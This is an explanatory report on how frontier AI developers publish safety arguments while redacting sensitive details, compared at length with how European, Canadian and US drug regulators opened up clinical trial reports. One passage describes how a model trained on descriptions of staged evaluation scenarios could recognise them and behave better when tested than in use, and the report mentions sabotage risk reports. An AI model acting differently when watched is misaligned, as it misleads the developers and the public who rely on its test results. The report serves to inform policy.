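# Publishing Frontier AI Safety Arguments Without Leaking Sensitive Details

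## What is in an AI safety argument, and why would anyone withhold part of it?

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems publish documents arguing that those systems are safe enough to use, but they withhold some details. A developer may black out a figure, describe a test without printing its questions, or leave out a passage, usually saying that the missing material would help an attacker or a competitor. Drug regulators have spent decades on a similar problem, because doctors and independent scientists want to check trial evidence that pharmaceutical companies regard as confidential.

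An AI system of this kind is usually called a frontier model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses "frontier AI" for general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. California's 2025 statute SB 53 (reproduced by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) instead defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. The statute addresses catastrophic risk, which roughly means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. It lists expert-level help with a biological weapon as one way a model could contribute to such an incident. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that developers began adding safeguards against that kind of misuse before anyone had firm proof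 of the danger.

### The parts of a safety argument

A safety argument is a case, backed by evidence, that an AI system's risks are acceptably low. Engineers call a formal, structured one a safety case, and the British nuclear industry has used the format since the 1960s. AI developers put their safety arguments mainly in system cards, which come out with a new model and describe its tests and safeguards, and in risk reports, which cover a developer's models as a whole.

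Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into an objective, arguments, evidence and a scope. The objective is a claim about outcomes, such as a ceiling on the yearly probability of a disaster, so showing that the developer followed good practice is not enough. The arguments break that claim into smaller claims that, if true, together establish it. The scope sets out the conditions under which the safety case holds, including its assumptions.

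The example below is invented, including its figures. Its structure comes from *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which does not specify the type of harm. The paper defines a "novice" as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Top claim | With its safeguards on, the model adds fewer than 5 expected deaths a year from biological attacks by novices. |
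| Sub-claim A | The model poses no serious biological risk except by helping novices. |
| Sub-claim B | Getting past the safeguards takes so long that few novices would gain from trying. |
| Sub-claim C | If somebody finds a faster way past, the company will notice and repair it within a month. |
| Evidence for B | Twenty paid testers spent 80 hours each trying to extract answers to 150 harmful requests written by biosecurity specialists. The typical tester got 4. |
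| Assumptions behind B | The testers are at least as able as real novices. The 150 requests cover what an attacker would need. The tested safeguards match the ones customers meet. The model behaves in testing as it does in use. |

Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model to convert "4 out of 150" into a number of deaths. The company estimates how many novices make an attempt each year, how long they persist, and how their chance of success grows with time spent. It then calculates the risk without the AI model, with an unprotected version, and with the safeguarded version. Suppose 100 novices try each year, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people on average. The expected toll is 100 × 0.00001 × 10,000, or 10 deaths a year. If the unprotected AI model raises the chance to 5 in 100,000, the expected toll becomes 50. If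 the safeguards lower the chance to 1.2 in 100,000, the expected toll is 12, so the AI model adds 2 deaths a year, which is under the ceiling of 5.

A reader who gets only the sentence "the added risk is below our threshold" cannot redo any of this. Even if the arithmetic were published, the weak point would probably be the assumption about the 150 requests. If the specialists left out the step at which novices usually fail, the testers' poor results mean very little. A reader would have to see the requests to check whether that step is missing, and the requests are close to a list of what an attacker would need to find out.

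*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also describes an "inability" safety case, which relies on the model's lack of skill rather than on safeguards. The model does badly on tasks chosen to track the dangerous ability, so it could not help much with anything dangerous. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to take this form, and expected it to stop working as models improved. Moving to safeguards makes publication harder because the company has to explain how its defences work and how often they fail, whereas with an inability case it mostly has test questions to protect.

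Safety engineers want the arguments to contain even more. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI safety cases concentrate on tests run around the time of release. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions their makers took throughout development, in which testing is only one step. If they are right, a full safety argument has to cover how the developer chose its training data and trained the model, which is some of its most closely guarded information. The published arguments would then be incomplete even without redactions. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written for the UK government's AI Security Institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system.

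### Four grounds for withholding detail

Redaction means removing a passage or figure from the published version of a document. Developers can defend it on four grounds, which are worth separating because disclosure hurts different people in each case.

One reason to withhold details is that some would help people cause harm. In the invented example, these are the 150 requests and, worse, the unprotected model's best answers to them. Researchers call such material an information hazard. It puts members of the public at risk, who have no say in what the company publishes and whom no later payment could compensate. The danger doesn't fade quickly, because correct laboratory advice stays correct. But this is a weak reason to withhold the number of testers, the hours they worked, the scoring rules or the share of requests they got answered, since these would help an attacker very little.

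Other details, such as the exact wording that got one tester past a filter, show where safeguards or security are weak. At least one redaction in Anthropic's 2026 report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might itself commit sabotage seems to belong partly in this category. Anthropic gave "public safety reasons" for the redaction. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had read the full text, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) suggested adding "operational security" to that label. Publishing a weakness harms the developer and, if someone exploits it, everybody else. The problem is often temporary, though, so delaying publication may be enough. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper retrains its filters on newly found attacks every 24 hours, and once a repair holds, the old attack is much safer to describe.

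A third sort of detail is a trade secret, or would speed up other developers. An earlier Anthropic report on sabotage redacted details of how the company filters training data, how it trains models and how one generation differs from the next. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepts that these details would plausibly benefit competitors. Disclosure would therefore hurt the developer, but secrecy may also benefit the public if faster progress everywhere leaves less time for safety work. That argument could well be true, but it also serves the company's commercial interests, so outsiders have reason to ask for more support than they would for a redacted pathogen protocol.

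Finally, publication can spoil a test. Models are trained on large amounts of text from the web, so a question posted online with its answer can end up in the next model's training data. That model may then recall the answer, in which case its score no longer measures skill. Suppose the invented company checks its last assumption, that the model behaves the same in testing as in use, with staged scenarios in which the model seems to be unobserved. A later model that was trained on descriptions of those scenarios might recognise them and behave better than it would in use. That would mislead everyone who relies on the later results, including the developer. People can read the questions without spoiling the test, as long as the questions stay off the open web.

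Information that would harm a company if published needs different rules from information that would endanger the public. When the harm is commercial, a regulator can weigh the company's lost advantage against what readers would gain, and can order publication, set a date when secrecy ends, or send the material to someone who does not compete with the company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that developers can give sensitive commercial information to government at little risk, so long as the government keeps it secure. A dangerous protocol would be unsafe to publish even if the company consented, so the only useful question is who needs to see it and can be trusted to keep it secret.

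The sorting has some odd results. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes recipients for each type of information. For biosecurity, a list of all the biology-related data used in training goes only to government, while the results of biological-risk tests also go to other participating developers and independent experts. The data list goes to fewer recipients because it is commercially sensitive and the larger group includes competitors. Yet decisions about which papers on dual-use biology (research with both peaceful and hostile uses) to leave out of training count as a safety measure, so they go to the larger group. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap and do not offer a precise boundary.

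### What withholding costs the reader

Developers also have motives for withholding information that they would be unlikely to give as reasons for a redaction. Kolt and colleagues note that reporting a risk can damage a company's reputation and expose it to lawsuits. SB 53 does not permit redaction for either reason. But the results of a test that went badly may be both dangerous to publish and embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell whether an omission protects the public or the company.

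Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, warns that without a procedure for deciding when the exception for hazardous information applies, it risks becoming "a cover for selective opacity". Navaie proposes a committee whose named members sign a form for each restriction. They must state who could misuse the material and how, how likely and how severe the misuse would be, whether a partial release would be enough, what level of access applies, and when the decision will be reviewed. The form has no similar questions about commercial loss, although Navaie accepts commercial confidentiality as a legitimate reason to restrict access, and a developer who gives that reason is judging its own interest.

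Without some check of this kind, readers must treat every gap in a safety argument the same way. Assuming that evidence exists behind each gap gives a careless developer credit for evidence it may not have, while discounting every gap denies a careful developer credit for strong evidence it cannot show.

A redaction matters most when it is material, meaning that it hides something a reader needs in order to judge the document's conclusion. METR found five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report, four of them labelled as intellectual property, and judged that disclosing them would not have improved the public's understanding of the risk much. (One of the four contained no intellectual property, though METR agreed that it was commercially sensitive.) In the 2025 report, METR found that two redacted items were relevant to its assessment: an estimate of how much more effective computing power had gone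 into Opus 4, and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from it. METR still thought Anthropic was right to withhold them. A redaction can therefore be justified and still leave the public unable to judge part of the argument.

Readers can tell that something is missing from a report when a redaction is marked, but not when material is simply left out. METR thought it valuable that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred in the 2025 report, because readers could then assume that the rest of the text was intact. During the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic gave METR information in private correspondence that did not appear in the report in any form, and METR did not examine whether leaving out each item was appropriate.

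### The comparison with drug trials

A clinical trial tests a treatment on people. In the standard design, researchers randomly assign participants to the new drug or to a comparison such as a placebo, preferably without participants or doctors knowing who got which. They then compare the groups on outcomes they chose beforehand in a written plan, the protocol. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a large enough difference in outcomes is good evidence of the drug's effect.

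A company that wants to sell a drug usually pays for the main trials itself. It submits the results to a regulator, together with laboratory, animal and manufacturing data. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration decides on the application. In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency assesses it and the European Commission grants the licence. Approval depends on whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use in stated patients. Like a safety argument, it has a limited scope, so a drug may be acceptable for advanced cancer but not for headaches.

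A single clinical trial produces three kinds of record, which differ greatly in detail. The journal article is the one most doctors see. It is perhaps ten pages long, and its authors choose what to emphasise. The clinical study report, which the company submits to regulators, sets out the methods, results and harms in detail, sometimes over thousands of pages. It follows a common format that regulators and companies from Europe, Japan and the United States agreed in 1995. Individual participant data are the records of each person in the trial, such as age, dose, measurements and side effects.

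A sceptic who has only the article can check that its conclusion fits the printed numbers. With the clinical study report, they can also check whether the article reports the outcomes specified in the protocol and whether it omits any harms. To recalculate the results, they need the individual participant data. In the invented AI example, "the typical tester got 4 out of 150" corresponds to the article. The test plan and the full results for all twenty testers correspond to the clinical study report, and the transcripts of their sessions correspond to the individual participant data.

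Drug companies have mostly defended secrecy by citing commercially confidential information, which is non-public information whose release could harm a company's legitimate economic interests. The other main concern is patient privacy. Privacy matters much less for AI models, because the vast majority of the information people want disclosed would not undermine it, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Navaie uses the drug comparison to argue that developers can publish their evidence while keeping their methods secret, just as drug companies publish trial protocols and data on side effects but withhold the recipe for a drug. That seems right for trade secrets, but it does not work for the 150 requests, because that evidence is itself dangerous, unlike a table of blood-pressure readings from a drug trial.

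## How did drug regulators come to publish trial evidence?

Until about 2010, drug regulators mostly treated companies' trial reports as confidential. The European, Canadian and American regulators have since made part of their files public. Outsiders forced most of these changes through complaints, lawsuits and legislation. The three regulators now publish quite different things.

### Europe: a complaint about slimming pills

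On 29 June 2007 Peter Gøtzsche and Anders Jørgensen, of the Nordic Cochrane Centre in Copenhagen, asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for the clinical study reports and protocols of 15 trials of two anti-obesity drugs, orlistat and rimonabant. They wanted to see whether the results held up after allowing for the many missing weight measurements. They also wanted to compare the reports with the published articles, because earlier comparisons had found that articles overstated benefits and understated harms (Gøtzsche and Jørgensen, 2011, *Opening up data at the European Medicines Agency*).

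European Union law gives citizens a right to see documents that EU bodies hold. An agency can refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) refused the researchers' request on commercial grounds, refused again on appeal, and answered none of their arguments. In October 2007 the researchers complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies. The Ombudsman has to rely on persuasion but can inspect any document an EU institution holds, and the inspection was decisive in this case.

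The European Ombudsman's decision closing the case lists further reasons EMA gave during the inquiry for withholding the reports. EMA said that competitors could use them to develop a similar drug or work out the company's long-term plans. It also said that removing personal data would take too much effort, since the file on one drug filled about 500 volumes of 300 to 400 pages each, and that it already published its own assessments of medicines. According to Gøtzsche and Jørgensen, EMA also argued that the documents would be worthless to them after redaction.

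In October 2009 the Ombudsman's staff inspected the files. They found no formulas, manufacturing processes or marketing plans, and both drugs already had patents. Patients were identified only by numbers, which outsiders could not link to names. EMA was partly right about the workload, because although the orlistat studies ran to no more than about 2,000 pages each, the rimonabant studies ran to between 4,000 and 26,000. But the Danish regulator had by then given the same researchers 14,309 pages on a third anti-obesity drug, a year after they asked.

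The Ombudsman, Nikiforos Diamandouros, reasoned that an agency must show how disclosure would "specifically and actually" undermine a commercial interest. EMA had not shown this, so he did not need to decide whether the public interest outweighed a real commercial secret. In May 2010 he found maladministration and recommended that EMA release the documents or give a convincing reason why it could not. In August EMA agreed to release them, and the researchers received them in February 2011, more than three and a half years after they had asked.

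### Release on request, and the companies' lawsuits

In November 2010 EMA extended the same approach to everyone, under what it now calls Policy 0043. Anyone can request a document, and EMA sends it after removing whatever it judges confidential. EMA reported that it had released over 1.9 million pages this way by April 2013 (European Medicines Agency, 2013).

Two American companies then sued the European Medicines Agency. AbbVie wanted to stop the release of three study reports on Humira, its best-selling anti-inflammatory drug, and InterMune wanted to protect its file on Esbriet, a lung medicine. Both said disclosure would give competitors an unfair advantage, according to Chemistry World's *Abbvie and Intermune sue the European Medicines Agency*. InterMune had reason to worry, because a competitor had requested its file, as Arnold & Porter's *Interim Relief Granted in Challenge to EMA's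 Decision* (2013) reports.

On 25 April 2013 the president of the EU's General Court blocked both releases until the court could hear the cases. EMA at first said it would keep deciding similar requests case by case. *European drug agency's attempts to improve transparency stalled by legal action* (2013) reports that the agency soon began refusing requests for trial data on approved drugs, because its lawyers had warned that openness could bring more lawsuits. The two companies' legal action therefore also temporarily blocked access to data on other companies' drugs.

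That November a more senior judge overturned the order protecting AbbVie. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on own-initiative inquiry OI/3/2014/FOR*, the judge wanted AbbVie to prove, for each specific piece of information it considered confidential, that serious and irreparable damage was likely. The General Court never ruled on the main question, because EMA and AbbVie settled in 2014 and agreed on a redacted version.

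A new Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, compared the redacted reports with the originals and sent EMA some 75 questions. According to BioWorld's *EMA in major climbdown on data transparency*, EMA admitted that 19 of them concerned information it should not have removed, and it had already lifted most of the other redactions in response to later requests. O'Reilly objected in particular that EMA had accepted AbbVie's general statements that certain data mattered to "ongoing" development, although the documents dated from 2007 at the latest. Outsiders could not have discovered this from the redacted text alone.

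The EU's highest court first ruled on access to drug-approval files in January 2020. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had decided to release, with some redactions, a clinical study report on PTC Therapeutics' medicine Translarna and toxicology reports on an MSD Animal Health veterinary product. Both companies opposed the release, arguing that the law should presume such reports entirely confidential.

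The judges disagreed. An EU body may presume that a whole class of documents is confidential, but it never has to, and it can always examine the document itself, as EMA had done. A company that objects must explain, before the agency decides, what the data are, what they are for and how their release would hurt it. A general warning that competitors might misuse the data is not enough. PTC had not told EMA which passages would harm it if released, and MSD had not identified any to the lower court, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020).

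The companies also argued that disclosure during the data exclusivity period, when makers of generic copies may not rely on the original company's trials, would disrupt later decisions on generics. The court replied that those would be separate decisions, and that the decision on the original medicine was already closed. It sided with EMA against the advice of its own Advocate General, as Bore (2020) points out in *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents*.

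The ruling mainly protects an agency that wants to disclose. It is less help to a researcher facing a reluctant agency, because the agency can still choose to presume confidentiality.

### Publication without a request

When the European Medicines Agency (EMA) releases documents on request, a researcher has to know roughly what exists, ask for it and wait, and EMA sends the result only to that researcher. In October 2016 EMA began to publish clinical reports automatically under a second policy, Policy 0070. EMA's *Clinical data publication* lists the published documents: the company's overview and summary of its evidence, the study reports, and three appendices that include the protocol and the statistical methods. The policy covers applications from 2015 onwards, including those that EMA rejected or the company withdrew. It leaves out individual participant data, which EMA originally hoped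 to add later.

The comparison below draws on the annexes to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) annual report for 2025 and on *Showcasing EMA's Clinical Data Publication and use by researchers*, a presentation by EMA's head of transparency, Henry-Eude (2025).

| | On request (Policy 0043) | Automatic (Policy 0070) |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | Somebody asks | A company applies to sell a medicine or add a use |
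| What it covers | Any document EMA holds | Clinical reports supporting the application |
| Who gets it | The person who asked | Anyone with a free EMA account |
| Pages released in 2025 | 207,730 | 2,439,274 |

Automatic publication produced almost twelve times as many pages as requests did. Requests still matter for documents it doesn't cover, such as older files and correspondence, but they move slowly. EMA had 421 requests that it had not started on.

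Policy 0070 has also proved easy to suspend. EMA stopped publishing new files at the end of 2018, when it was preparing to move from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit. The pandemic then prolonged the suspension, though EMA did publish files for COVID-19 products. In September 2023, it resumed publication for medicines with new active substances. In 2025, it extended this to all new applications, including refused and withdrawn ones, and to new uses of existing medicines, but not to generics or biosimilars (close copies of biological drugs).

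Certara, a company that helps drug makers prepare these documents, estimates that nearly 1,800 packages from the missing years remain unpublished. Speaking for the EMA team that runs the scheme, Quigley (2024) proposed in *Clinical data publication* to publish old files only when somebody asks for them. That would save staff time and release the most wanted files first, but it would bring back the problem that Policy 0070 was meant to solve, at least for medicines from those years.

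### Canada: a statute, then a judge

In 2014 Canada's Parliament passed the Protecting Canadians from Unsafe Drugs Act, known as Vanessa's Law after Vanessa Young, a teenager who died in 2000 while taking a prescription drug for a digestive complaint. One provision allows, but does not require, the health minister to disclose a company's confidential business information without its consent to someone whose work protects public health.

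Peter Doshi, an American researcher, tested the provision by asking the regulator, Health Canada, for unpublished trial reports on three vaccines against human papillomavirus and on the flu drugs Tamiflu and Relenza. (Tamiflu was already the subject of a long dispute over missing trial reports.) Health Canada would share the material only if Doshi signed a confidentiality agreement, and he refused.

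In *Doshi v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2018), the Federal Court held that Health Canada's blanket confidentiality policy was unreasonable because it ignored the law's aim of making trials more transparent. Health Canada had to hand over the complete study reports and the electronic datasets, including the records of individual participants, according to Smart & Biggar's *First judicial consideration of Vanessa's Law*. Doshi first had to file a declaration of conflicts of interest, according to Fasken's *Federal Court finds that Health Canada cannot withhold clinical trial data* (2018).

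In Europe, the dispute was over whether trial reports are commercially confidential at all. The Canadian provision avoids that dispute by letting the minister disclose information that everyone agrees is confidential, provided the purpose is public health. It also limits who can receive the information. Doshi had to be someone whose work protects health, whereas the EU's access law gives a competitor the same right as a doctor.

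New regulations in March 2019 made disclosure routine in Canada. Once Health Canada reaches a final decision on a product, most of the clinical information in the application stops being confidential, and Health Canada publishes it on an online portal. It phased this in over four years, starting with new drugs and then adding new uses, generics and higher-risk medical devices. It also publishes information on products that it rejected or that companies withdrew. By the third year the portal held more than 160 submissions, according to *Optimizing the Data Available Via Health Canada's Clinical Information Portal*. People can also request older files.

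The public release excludes individual patient records, according to Torys' *Public access to clinical information on drugs and medical devices granted* (2019), so the portal offers less detail than Doshi won in court. The portal does cover generic drugs, which Europe leaves out. Health Canada has since turned to trials that are still under way or never led to an application. In July 2026 it opened a search portal for the trials it authorises and issued guidance on registering them and reporting their results. The guidance is not yet binding, according to Fasken's *Health Canada Launches Clinical Trial Search Portal and Registration and Results Disclosure* (2026).

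### The United States: the regulator's own analysis

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes its own reviewers' assessments but generally not the company's study reports. Its statisticians often recalculate the main results from individual participant data. A 2007 statute requires the FDA to post the reviews within 30 days of approving a drug with a new active ingredient. The redacted reviews give readers an expert and sometimes very critical second opinion, but readers cannot check it against the company's report. In 2018 the FDA began a voluntary pilot to publish parts of the study reports for up to nine drugs. It published them for one and ended the pilot in 2020.

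Anyone can request the reports under the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. From 1974, many courts decided whether information was confidential by asking whether disclosure was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about individual shops' food stamp revenue. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.

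The American position is nearly the reverse of the European one. PTC lost because it could not say what harm disclosure would do, while an American company can make a strong case for withholding its reports by showing that it has always kept them private. Since 2016, Congress has also required agencies to reasonably foresee harm before they withhold anything. But in *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court held that harm to the company's commercial interests is enough, and upheld the FDA's refusal to release parts of the file on a muscular dystrophy drug.

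The best-known American case was mainly about how fast the FDA had to release documents. In September 2021 Public Health and Medical Professionals for Transparency sued for the agency's file on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. The FDA counted about 329,000 pages and offered to process 500 a month, which would have taken some 55 years. In January 2022 a federal judge in Texas ordered it to release 55,000 a month, which would take six months. In December 2024 the judge ordered it to release the vaccine's emergency-authorisation file as well.

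In 2025 the FDA opened another part of its archive without a court order. When it declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why. It had normally kept these letters secret, so the public had to rely on what the company chose to announce. In 2015 FDA staff compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases and found that the releases reflected only 14% of the statements in the letters. In July 2025 the FDA published about 200 letters on drugs that it had later approved. In September it added 89 more, covering withdrawn and pending applications, and promised to publish future letters promptly.

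At the start of 2026, outsiders could read the FDA's reasons for approving a drug and, increasingly, its reasons for refusing one. They still had to file a request, and sometimes a lawsuit, to get the study reports.

### What became of the predicted harms

Companies warned mainly that competitors would profit from disclosure. Drug companies do use the system, and made 336 of the 732 requests that EMA received in 2025, while universities and research institutes made 137. Consultants and law firms, some of them presumably working for drug companies, made another 151. Drug companies would be unlikely to request the documents this often if they had no commercial value, so the objection has some substance.

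Evidence of actual damage is much harder to find. PTC and MSD had a strong incentive to identify a harmful passage but did not do so in time. Companies also request little secrecy when EMA publishes automatically. *Transparency on Clinical Data* (Quigley, 2023) reports that EMA published 46 COVID-19 files in 2022, that companies proposed commercial redactions in seven, and that EMA accepted some in three. However, COVID-19 products were under unusual public pressure, and a company that learns something useful from a competitor's file is unlikely to announce it. The lack of proven losses suggests that the harm is usually small, but it doesn't rule out occasional large losses.

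Another worry was free-riding, where a manufacturer could take the published reports to a regulator in another country and win approval without running its own trials. EMA made a version of this argument against Gøtzsche and Jørgensen, citing a world trade agreement that protects trial data from "unfair commercial use". EMA's website terms now forbid using the documents to obtain marketing approval anywhere, though it is not obvious how EMA would enforce this abroad.

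The objection about workload has held up best. EMA suspended automatic publication for nearly five years because it lacked capacity, and its queue of requests remains long, though the objection had sounded like an excuse when EMA earlier applied it to 15 studies. Regulators can move some of the work to the companies. Under Policy 0070, the company prepares the redacted version and must justify each commercial redaction, and EMA checks the result.

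In December 2025 the drug company Biohaven filed a lawsuit that is harder to answer. Biohaven had withdrawn its application for a medicine called Dazluma, and EMA decided to publish an assessment report on the withdrawal. The company wants the entire report kept confidential until its patent proceedings are over. In 2010 the Ombudsman could dismiss the risk to patents partly because orlistat and rimonabant were already patented, but that reasoning may not apply to a drug whose patents are still in dispute. Biohaven is also asking only for a delay, which is much easier to defend than the permanent secrecy AbbVie first wanted.

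## How do drug regulators decide what may be redacted?

When the European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes a clinical study report under Policy 0070, its automatic publication scheme, the company that wrote the report can ask to redact passages for commercial reasons. The company must justify each proposed redaction, and EMA gives a reason for accepting or rejecting it. Passages that could identify patients go through a separate process with a different test, and probably account for far more of the redacted text.

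EMA's *External guidance on the implementation of the European Medicines Agency policy* (2016) sets out the rules for companies. EMA issued the current version, 1.5, in May 2025. For the chapter on commercial redactions, EMA's *Summary of changes to the 'External guidance'* (2025) lists only updated links and the removal of one column from a form, so the test for those redactions has not changed.

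### What counts as commercially confidential

EMA defines commercially confidential information as information in a clinical report that is not publicly available and whose disclosure "may undermine the legitimate economic interest" of the company. Both conditions must hold, so a company cannot redact a result merely because it has never published it. EMA gives that argument as an example of an insufficient justification.

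EMA has not said how much harm it takes to "undermine" an interest. When it consulted on companion guidance covering the rest of a drug application, a respondent asked it to clarify the word. EMA declined, replying that the guidance was meant to provide general principles. The EU court's 2020 ruling partly fills this gap by requiring companies to explain the specific harm.

EMA rules out redacting large categories of information in advance, so most decisions don't depend on the definition. It refuses to redact anything already public, and it expects companies to search their own websites, trial registries, other regulators' websites and the scientific literature before they request a redaction. It also refuses to redact common practice. If a competitor could work out a passage from textbooks or regulatory guidelines, the passage is not confidential, even if nobody has published those exact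 words.

EMA also keeps a list of information that readers need in order to understand a trial, and it publishes this in the public interest. The list includes:

- the outcomes that the trial measured
- the protocol and all amendments to it, with the reasons for them
- the justification for the number of participants
- the statistical methods, including how the company filled in missing values
- side effects, even from studies of uses that EMA has not approved
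- the purpose and outcome of audits and inspections
- advice from regulators on the completed studies behind the approved use

A company with a weak trial would gain the most from hiding these items. For example, without seeing the amendments, a reader could not tell whether the company had changed the main outcome partway through the trial.

The information that may still be redacted is mostly technical detail and future plans. The name and general description of a laboratory method are never confidential, but an unusual detail of how the company runs it can be. EFPIA (2024), the European drug industry's trade association, took a broader view in its comments on the companion guidance. It stated that companies regard all information about manufacturing as confidential, including analytical methods and the formulation.

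EMA tells companies to mark only the words or figures that qualify for redaction. It discourages them from proposing to redact whole pages, subsections or tables when only some of the content is sensitive. If a dose is confidential, the company can hide the number but not the unit, so "2.5 mL/kg" becomes "xx mL/kg". A company can still ask to redact an entire table if it can justify redacting every element.

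### From proposal to publication

EMA starts the process while it is still assessing the drug by sending the company a list of the documents it expects to publish. The company has 14 days to agree or to argue that some fall outside the policy. For a new drug, the company must submit its proposed redactions within 30 days of the opinion from EMA's scientific committee. EMA's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP)* (2025), a set of questions and answers for companies, describes these steps.

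The company highlights every proposed redaction in the reports. For each document with commercial redactions, it fills in a justification table with the page, section, exact words and reason for hiding them. EMA records its decision and reasons in the last two columns. If the company highlights a passage but leaves it out of the table, EMA sends the proposal back. If the company proposes no commercial redactions in a document, EMA does not check that document for them.

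The previous edition of EMA's questions and answers, *Clinical Data Publication (CDP)* (2023), set out a timetable of up to 84 days. EMA checked by day 10 that the package was complete and sent its decisions by day 47. The company had until day 54 to say whether it agreed and until day 74 to deliver the final version. If EMA asked for clarification and the company failed to provide it, EMA rejected the redaction.

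Companies and EMA can do much of the negotiation before the formal submission. EMA now offers to look at sample redactions in advance, and recommends that companies settle their requests to redact commercial information then.

A company that still disagrees can ask the EU's General Court to block publication of the disputed passages. In the meantime, EMA publishes a version with the redactions the company wants, and replaces it once the court has decided. A lawsuit therefore delays only the disputed passages, whereas AbbVie's 2013 lawsuit delayed all three of its Humira reports.

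The public does not see this correspondence. EMA does not publish its decisions on commercial redactions, and it asks companies to leave the completed justification tables out of the final package. A reader who sees a blacked-out figure cannot find out what harm the company predicted or why EMA believed it.

### An accepted request and a rejected one

The two requests below are invented, but they follow EMA's guidance. A company has applied to sell a new migraine drug and wants to redact two sentences in one of its study reports.

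| | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the report | Page 212, choice of dose | Page 340, statistical methods |
| Text to redact | "We will test 40 mg in cluster headache from March." | "We replaced missing diary entries with the patient's last entry." |
| Company's justification | We have not announced or registered this trial. A competitor with a similar drug could read the sentence and start its own trial first. | The method is our intellectual property. We spent considerable time and money on it. |
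| EMA's decision | Accepted | Rejected |
| EMA's reason | The sentence would reveal a specific, unannounced programme. | Readers need to know how the company handled missing data, and the company has not shown how disclosure would harm it. |

The first request succeeds because the company identifies the programme, connects the specific words it wants to redact to that programme, and explains how a competitor would use them. The request would fail if the planned trial already appeared in a public registry, or if the company's only justification were that it had not yet applied to sell the drug for cluster headache. EMA considers that justification insufficient.

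The second justification closely resembles one that EMA lists as insufficient. The cost of developing a method doesn't show that publishing it would cause a loss. A better argument would probably fail too, because statistical methods are on the list of information that readers need. For example, if patients stop filling in their diaries because the drug makes them ill, carrying their last entry forward counts them as if nothing had changed, which could make the drug look better than it is. Gøtzsche and Jørgensen had a similar concern about missing weight measurements when they asked for the reports on slimming pills.

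### Health Canada's test

Canada's definition of confidential business information is more demanding on paper. Under its Food and Drugs Act, the information must not be public, the company must have taken reasonable steps to keep it that way, and it must have economic value because it is secret. Disclosing it would also have to cause the company a material financial loss or give its competitors a material financial gain.

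That definition matters little for clinical information once Health Canada has decided whether to approve the drug, because the 2019 regulations then end confidentiality with only two exceptions. A company can still withhold information that it did not use to support the drug's proposed use, and descriptions of tests, methods or assays that only it uses. It has to show that a passage fits one of these exceptions, rather than argue, as it would in Europe, that publication would cause harm. In the invented case, the cluster headache plan would probably fit the first exception. The rule for missing diary entries would fit neither, since the company relied on it and many others use it.

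The two regulators seem to reach similar results. PHUSE's *Protecting Commercially Confidential Information (CCI) While Complying with the European Union Clinical* (2026), a white paper from an association of clinical data specialists, compares them and finds that they publish almost the same types of document. They have also begun a pilot in which only one regulator reviews a package and both publish it. EMA offers this when the two assess a drug in parallel. The pilot would be hard to run if their tests often led to different results.

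Both also judge the reports late, when less of their content is still confidential. PHUSE points out that a dose may be confidential early in a drug's development but not after the company has filed a patent. Regulators accept significantly less as confidential after approval than at the start of a trial.

### How much EMA lets companies hide

EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) gives the fullest figures. In that first year of publication, EMA released files from 54 applications, and companies proposed commercial redactions in 28 of them. They made 454 requests, with a passage repeated within a document counted only once. EMA accepted 24% of the requests and rejected the rest. The accepted redactions appeared on 134 of 1,308,244 pages, or about one page in 10,000.

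When EMA rejects a request, it gives one or more of five standard reasons. The figures below add up to more than the 345 rejected requests because EMA gave more than one reason for some of them.

| EMA's reason for rejection | Requests |
|---|---|
| The company has not clearly shown how disclosure would harm it | 216 |
| The information is already public | 172 |
| The information is common knowledge | 61 |
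| Disclosure is in the public interest | 57 |
| The justification does not match the text | 50 |

Half of the redaction requests that EMA rejected concerned information that was already public, which suggests that many companies had not checked whether it was. The most common reason for rejection was that the company had justified its request poorly, which applied at least in part to 216 requests. This reason is harder to interpret, because a few of those requests may have involved information that really was confidential.

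Of the 109 redaction requests that EMA accepted, 39 concerned the exact composition of a product, 24 laboratory method details, 18 plans for future development and 11 contracts with suppliers. None of these categories seems likely to contain evidence that a drug does not work, although EMA accepted one request to hide results under the heading of future plans.

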